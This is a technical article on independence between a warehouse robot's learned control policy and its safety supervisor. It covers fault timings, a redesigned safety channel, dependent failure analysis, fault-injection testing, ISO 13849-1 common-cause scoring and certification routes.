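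Each chip has its own memory, storage, watchdog and power domain. Each processes camera images, detects people and produces a stop signal without waiting for the other. The chips exchange heartbeats over a serial link, and each measures the other's supply voltages directly, so it can detect a brownout that stops the other's software. Each chip stores only the newest image to keep its data fresh.

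In three scenes with one or more workers, the average time from image to decision was between 35 and 40 ms. The longest time in 10,000 cycles was 57.7 ms, in which the warehouse robot would travel 8.7 cm. Huang and colleagues treat this as the worst case, but 10,000 cycles at 35 ms each last only about six minutes, so they could easily have missed a delay that occurs once an hour.

They also injected four faults.

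| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Accelerator hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Power brownout | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The two-second limit for sensor faults is meant to avoid false alarms, but the warehouse robot would travel 3 m in that time and have to rely on the other channel's sensor data. While one chip restarts, which takes 40 seconds, the other keeps working, so a robot that continues to move has only one channel. Huang and colleagues argue that safety is never compromised in this period, but this holds only under their assumption of a single fault.

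None of the four faults affects both chips at once. Separate memory and power domains prevent some common-cause failures, but a dip in a shared incoming supply could restart both chips and leave the robot unsupervised for 40 s. The two channels also use the same type of chip and the same detection software, so they may well miss the same person. Huang and colleagues present the prototype as a step towards Category 3 and Performance Level d of ISO 13849, the machine safety standard, and do not claim full certification. Category 3 requires that no single fault disables the safety function, and d is the second-highest of five performance levels. The results show that two-channel camera supervision is fast enough on cheap hardware, but they are much weaker evidence that the channels are independent.

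### The warehouse robot redesigned

The warehouse robot originally ran everything on one module. In the new design, that module still runs the policy and the person-recognition network, while a separate safety controller runs the geometric check on two processors. Each processor controls one of the drives' two STO inputs, which gives a one-out-of-two arrangement without a voter.

| Resource | Redesigned safety channel | What the two sides still share |
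|---|---|---|
| GPU | The geometric check needs none | The detector and the policy share the GPU, in separate contexts |
| Processor and operating system | The controller has its own two processors and does not run Linux | Nothing while the robot runs |
| Clock | The controller measures every timeout on its own oscillators | Network time, used only to compare positions |
| Network | The scanner and both stop wires connect directly to the controller | The drive bus, which carries speed limits under a safety protocol |
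| Power supply | An isolated converter and a capacitor supply the controller | The battery |

The drives enforce the speed limit and calculate their own braking ramp. If safety messages stop arriving over the bus, the drives brake without waiting for a command. Spring-applied brakes, built to stop wheels turning at full speed, engage when the controller removes its enable signal. After any such stop, a person has to release the robot.

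Suppose Linux crashes at 1.5 m/s while a person stands 3 m ahead. The module stops sending frames on the drive bus, and after 100 ms the drives start to brake. The robot travels about 0.7 m and stops 2.3 m from the person. If the drives failed to react, the controller would withdraw permission when the scanner measured about 2.3 m. The spring-applied brakes would then slow the robot, also at 2 m/s², and it would stop about 1.5 m from the person. Neither way of stopping depends on the GPU, Linux or the module's clock.

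If the designers choose an IGX T5000 module, its island can add a third permission. The island could stop the robot when it detects a memory or voltage fault, before the policy acts on corrupted data. This uses the main advantage of integration without relying on the island for the final stop, but it causes a few more needless stops.

The weakest shared part is now the scanner, because both of the controller's processors use its distance readings. If its beam passes above a fork near the floor, both processors allow the robot to move. A second scanner, mounted lower and able to stop the robot independently, would cover that gap better than a third processor using the same readings.

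## Testing whether two channels are independent

To find out whether one event can still disable both the redesigned warehouse robot's policy and its safety channel, engineers first search for everything the two share, then deliberately cause faults and time how long the robot takes to stop. They can't rely on the design diagram, which shows little in common except a battery, because it includes only what its designers thought to draw.

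### Dependent failure analysis

The search is called a dependent failure analysis, and it could proceed as follows.

1. Trace each side's path from sensor to motor. For the safety channel, this means everything it needs to detect a person, decide to stop and bring the robot to a standstill.
2. List what each part of the path depends on, including power, timing, data, cooling, mounting, software and settings.
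3. Mark every item that appears on both lists.
4. Describe how each shared item could make the policy dangerous while leaving the safety channel silent, late or wrong.
5. Choose a measure. Analog Devices recommends using separate resources where possible, and otherwise monitoring the shared one, for example with a circuit that detects overvoltage and undervoltage.
6. Choose a test of that measure and a limit that the robot has to meet.

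The first step must cover the whole path from sensor to actuator. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that functions with different sensors may still depend on the same final actuator, power source or configuration procedure. On the warehouse robot, the policy uses a camera and the safety channel uses a laser scanner, but both paths end at the same drives.

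A list of connections also leaves out parts that are close together but not connected. In 1989, a DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic systems when an engine disk broke apart, although the systems were physically isolated from one another. Aircraft engineers therefore check each zone of an aircraft for the damage that a single burst or leak could do. Robot engineers can do the same by removing the covers and checking which parts share each compartment and cable duct.

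Suppose the analysis of the redesigned robot finds three oversights. The module and the safety controller share an enclosure cooled by a single fan, both stop wires enter the drives through the same connector, and the policy's software and the controller read the braking deceleration from the same settings file. With the battery, that gives four rows.

| Shared item | Possible joint failure | Measure | Test |
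|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | The policy commands full acceleration, and the voltage dip resets both computers | Wide-range converter and capacitor for the controller; permission stays off after a restart | At full speed, lower the supply to 38 V, then to 8 V, then disconnect it |
| Cooling fan | The module slows down and the policy reacts late, while the controller becomes too hot to work reliably | A second fan, and a temperature limit at which the controller withdraws permission | Stop the fan under full load in the hottest permitted surroundings |
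| Connector for both stop wires | A crushed connector joins both wires to 24 V, so neither of the controller's processors can remove the motors' torque | Separate connectors, and test pulses on each wire | Connect both wires to 24 V |
| Settings file | The file gives 3 m/s² but the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², so the policy drives too fast and the controller brakes 19 cm too late | The controller stores its own measured value and rejects a higher one | Load the wrong value and try to drive |

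A shared fan is easy to miss because it carries no data or signals between the two computers. An early edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1999) has a separate table for ventilation and heating, alongside the tables for the power supply, the watchdog and the clock.

### Fault-injection tests

The analysis predicts how the robot will respond to a fault. In a fault-injection test, engineers cause the fault and measure the response.

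| Fault | How to cause it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU process crashes | Make the policy's program write to an invalid GPU address | Stop, because no new movement commands arrive |
| The kernel halts | Use the command with which Linux can crash itself | Brake when the drives' 100 ms watchdog expires |
| A clock stops | Stop the module's oscillator, then each of the controller's | Brake, whichever oscillator has stopped |
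| The network floods | Fill the internal Ethernet with traffic | Stop for obstacles as quickly as before |
| A supply fails | Disconnect each supply alone, then all together | Apply the brakes and stay still when power returns |

In the first test, engineers may well be surprised to find that after the policy's process dies, a separate program on the module still sends frames to the drives and repeats the last speed command. The drives' watchdog doesn't trip because the frames keep arriving. The person detector has also stopped, so the controller lowers the speed limit to 0.5 m/s, and the robot creeps forward until the scanner detects an obstacle. Once the test has revealed this fault, engineers can fix it by having the frame program reject old commands.

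Each test should record the time from the fault to standstill. In the kernel test, the robot should take 0.87 s and 0.74 m to stop from full speed. If the drives braked at 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it would need 1.62 s and 1.3 m, but the alarm would sound at the same moment.

This figure is also part of the specification. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the current edition of the machine safety standard requires designers to specify the permitted time between the demand for a safety function and the safe state, how the machine behaves when it loses energy, and when it may restart.

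The measuring equipment needs its own battery and clock. A log on the module ends when the kernel halts, and if the module's oscillator runs at half speed, a stop that took two seconds is logged as one second.

Engineers should also test the robot in poor condition, with worn brakes, its heaviest load and a low battery. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the separation needed when a robot moves at 1 m/s towards a person who walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot needs 1.90 m if it has a reaction time of 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 2.86 m if the reaction takes 60 ms longer, the brakes achieve only 1.2 m/s² and the position is 10 cm less certain. The weaker brakes account for 70 cm of the difference.

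Fault injection is much better at disproving independence than at proving it. One successful run proves little, because the outcome may depend on what the computers were doing when the fault occurred. Suppose engineers halt the kernel 300 times at random moments and the robot always stops in time. If the runs are independent, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the robot would fail to stop in time in fewer than 1 per cent of such crashes. Lowering that bound to 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the result would limit q, the share of dangerous policy failures that also disable the supervisor, only for kernel crashes.

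Test results also go out of date, and Yang and colleagues say engineers should renew their evidence after certain changes, including a new model, sensor, firmware version or calibration. In their hypothetical example, a camera update leaves a robot's task success at 96 per cent but raises its 99th-percentile response time from 72 to 128 ms, so a team that monitored only task success would miss the delay.

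Published robot tests from 2025 and 2026 cover only parts of this programme. Each fault in Huang and colleagues' tests hit only one of their two chips, and Nesti and colleagues did not report crashing the Linux system that runs the policy.

Negri proposes testing his warehouse supervisor with injected faults (unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift and degraded sensors). To pass, the supervisor must order a speed of at most 0.5 m/s within two seconds. This criterion applies to the order, not to the robot's actual speed, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s could travel 3 m before the supervisor gives the order. Negri's slides from March 2026 describe plans for simulations, a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month trial with 120, but contain no results.

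None of the three reports how long the robot takes to stop after a fault that affects both channels. They are a small sample, and manufacturers may measure this without publishing the results.

### The ISO 13849-1 points score

ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, and sorts their architecture into five categories. Category B requires sound basic design, and Category 1 adds well-tried components. In Category 2, a test channel checks the channel that performs the safety function, much as an external watchdog checks a supervisor. Category 3 requires the function to tolerate any single fault, which usually takes two channels, and Category 4 also requires it to survive an accumulation of undetected faults. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) states that Category B can reach at most level b, Category 1 level c, Category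 2 level d, and Categories 3 and 4 level e.

Categories 2, 3 and 4 also need at least 65 of 100 points for measures against common-cause failures. The designer gets either all of a measure's points or none. The last column shows the scores for the redesigned robot's safety controller, assuming that its two processors are identical, run the same program and now have separate connectors.

| Measure | Points available | Safety controller |
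|---|---|---|
| Physical separation of the channels' signal paths | 15 | 15 |
| Diverse technology, design or physical principles | 20 | 0 |
| Protection against overloading | 15 | 15 |
| Well-tried components | 5 | 0 |
| Failure analysis during development | 5 | 5 |
| Training in common-cause failures | 5 | 5 |
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 | 25 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions | 10 | 10 |
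| Total | 100 | 75 |

(The processors get nothing for well-tried components because the standard rules out complex components.)

The controller passes comfortably, although one programming error could crash both processors. A subsystem built from well-tried relays could pass without separation or diversity, because the other six measures total 65 points, which is just enough. Searching for shared causes, which is the purpose of the procedure described above, earns at most 5 points.

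Hauke and colleagues say the standard's simplified method equates 65 points with a β of 2 per cent, where β is the share of failures that have a common cause. They call the method a coarse approximation and say β can only be estimated without a precise failure analysis. They also warn that a β of 10 per cent or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. That seems a little strong, since two such channels could still fail together as little as a tenth as often as one fails alone, but the calculated benefit does depend heavily on the estimate of β. A newer technical report in the same series, ISO's *Safety of machinery*, calculates failure rates with more detailed models, but the common-cause factor is still an input.

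A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the channels of a safety function, and a robot's learned policy is not one of them. The controller would still get 75 points if its two processors shared a power converter with the policy's GPU, as long as the converter had adequate overload protection. The score therefore gives no estimate of q.

The 2023 edition requires better reasoning from designers, who have to assess the measures for the expected use, including foreseeable faults and misuse, and document the assessment. But according to DGUV, they usually do this for each subsystem separately. The scanner, the controller and the drives could each pass even though no assessment covers the battery or the enclosure's fan, which serves more than one of them.

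A passing score is reasonable evidence that the designers took the usual precautions. To support a claim that the policy and the supervisor are independent, they also need the list of shared items and the test results.

### Redundancy on one chip

Annex E of IEC 61508-2 sets additional requirements for redundant channels on a single chip. It starts from a β of 33 per cent, adjusts it for features of the chip and allows a final value of up to 25 per cent. At that limit, two channels would fail together at least a quarter as often as a single channel fails. For separate logic channels, the standard's ordinary checklist never gives a β above 5 per cent.

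Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits Used in Variable Speed Drives* notes that the annex covers only digital circuits. This gap is significant because voltage regulators and other analog parts are a likely source of faults that reach both channels. In a companion article, *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits*, the author doubts that any single chip can support a claim above SIL 3.

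Engineers disagree about how much a second chip helps. eeNews Europe's *functional safety for integrated circuits* argues that a monitor on the same chip usually has a different design from the circuit it checks, so if both fail together, the likely causes are interference, power supply problems or overheating. These would probably also affect a monitor on another chip. This argument is plausible for two chips side by side on one board, but much less convincing for a controller with its own power converter and cooling, which protect it from power supply problems and overheating.

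According to the German trade magazine Computer&Automation, the changes planned for the next edition of IEC 61508 include an explicit warning about using a chip's internal diagnostics to detect failures in the same chip, unless the manufacturer developed the chip under that standard.

### Counting policy-independent barriers

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that does take the policy into account. Engineers list the hazards that they consider intolerable and calculate

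coverage = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier / all critical hazards

A barrier counts as policy-independent if it actuates without relying on the learned policy. Examples include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit and an independently evaluated filter that checks the policy's commands.

Suppose the original warehouse robot, with everything on one module and a stop-on-command supervisor, has four critical hazards. Its base could hit a person, its arm could hit a person, it could drive off a loading dock, and its battery could overheat. The supervisor runs as a separate Linux process and can stop the robot in the first three cases. The battery management system disconnects the battery if it overheats. None of these barriers relies on the policy to act, so coverage is 100 per cent.

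Then the policy's GPU driver crashes the kernel. The supervisor stops working, and the drives continue at their last commanded speed. Only the battery still has a working barrier, so coverage falls to 25 per cent. The original robot scored 100 per cent before the crash, and the redesigned robot would too, so the measure cannot distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They state that the measure is neither a risk estimate nor a certification threshold, and that a barrier is only as dependable as the sensing, timing and integrity of its channel. But this caution is in the text, and a manager or customer will probably see only the percentage.

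The measure is more useful for deciding what to check again after retraining the policy. Hazards without a policy-independent barrier need new evidence. For the others, Yang and colleagues would mainly renew the evidence when the barrier's own channel, sensing or timing changes, or when the robot's operating conditions change. On shared hardware, however, retraining can change the timing. A larger policy may keep the GPU busy for longer and delay the supervisor, even if the supervisor's code is unchanged.

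A stricter version would count only barriers that still work after a particular shared resource fails. Engineers would use the fault-injection results to calculate it separately for the GPU, the operating system, the clock, the network and the power supply. The original robot would then score 25 per cent for the operating system, and its designers would know which dependency to remove.

### Rules and certificates

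ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, applies to the warehouse robot's arm. It sets requirements for individual safety functions and refers to ISO 13849-1 or a comparable IEC standard for how to meet them, so the limits of the points score apply to the arm too.

The EU Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, keeps the directive's requirement that a fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that keeps driving after its only computer crashes would almost certainly fail that requirement, whatever its score. The regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before delivery. A designer can largely avoid that question by giving a geometric check the final decision.

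Neither of these documents explains how to assess a neural network that performs a safety function, and DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for AI software. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on AI and functional safety, should help to fill this gap. Negri's slides from March list it as expected in 2026, and NVIDIA still described it as upcoming when launching Halos for Robotics later in the year. NVIDIA, one of the main suppliers of shared hardware, leads work on the specification.

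NVIDIA also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which is accredited by the American body ANAB. The lab checks whether a robot maker has correctly integrated NVIDIA's requirements for safety, AI safety and cybersecurity, then issues an inspection certificate and a report. The maker takes these to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, which issues the final certificate for the finished robot.

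NVIDIA says this saves time because the agency doesn't have to assess the platform from scratch. That is reasonable for the chip and its software, but the battery, the fan and the connectors are part of the robot maker's design. The agency should therefore ask for the maker's dependent failure analysis and fault-injection results from the complete robot, including the time to standstill in each test.
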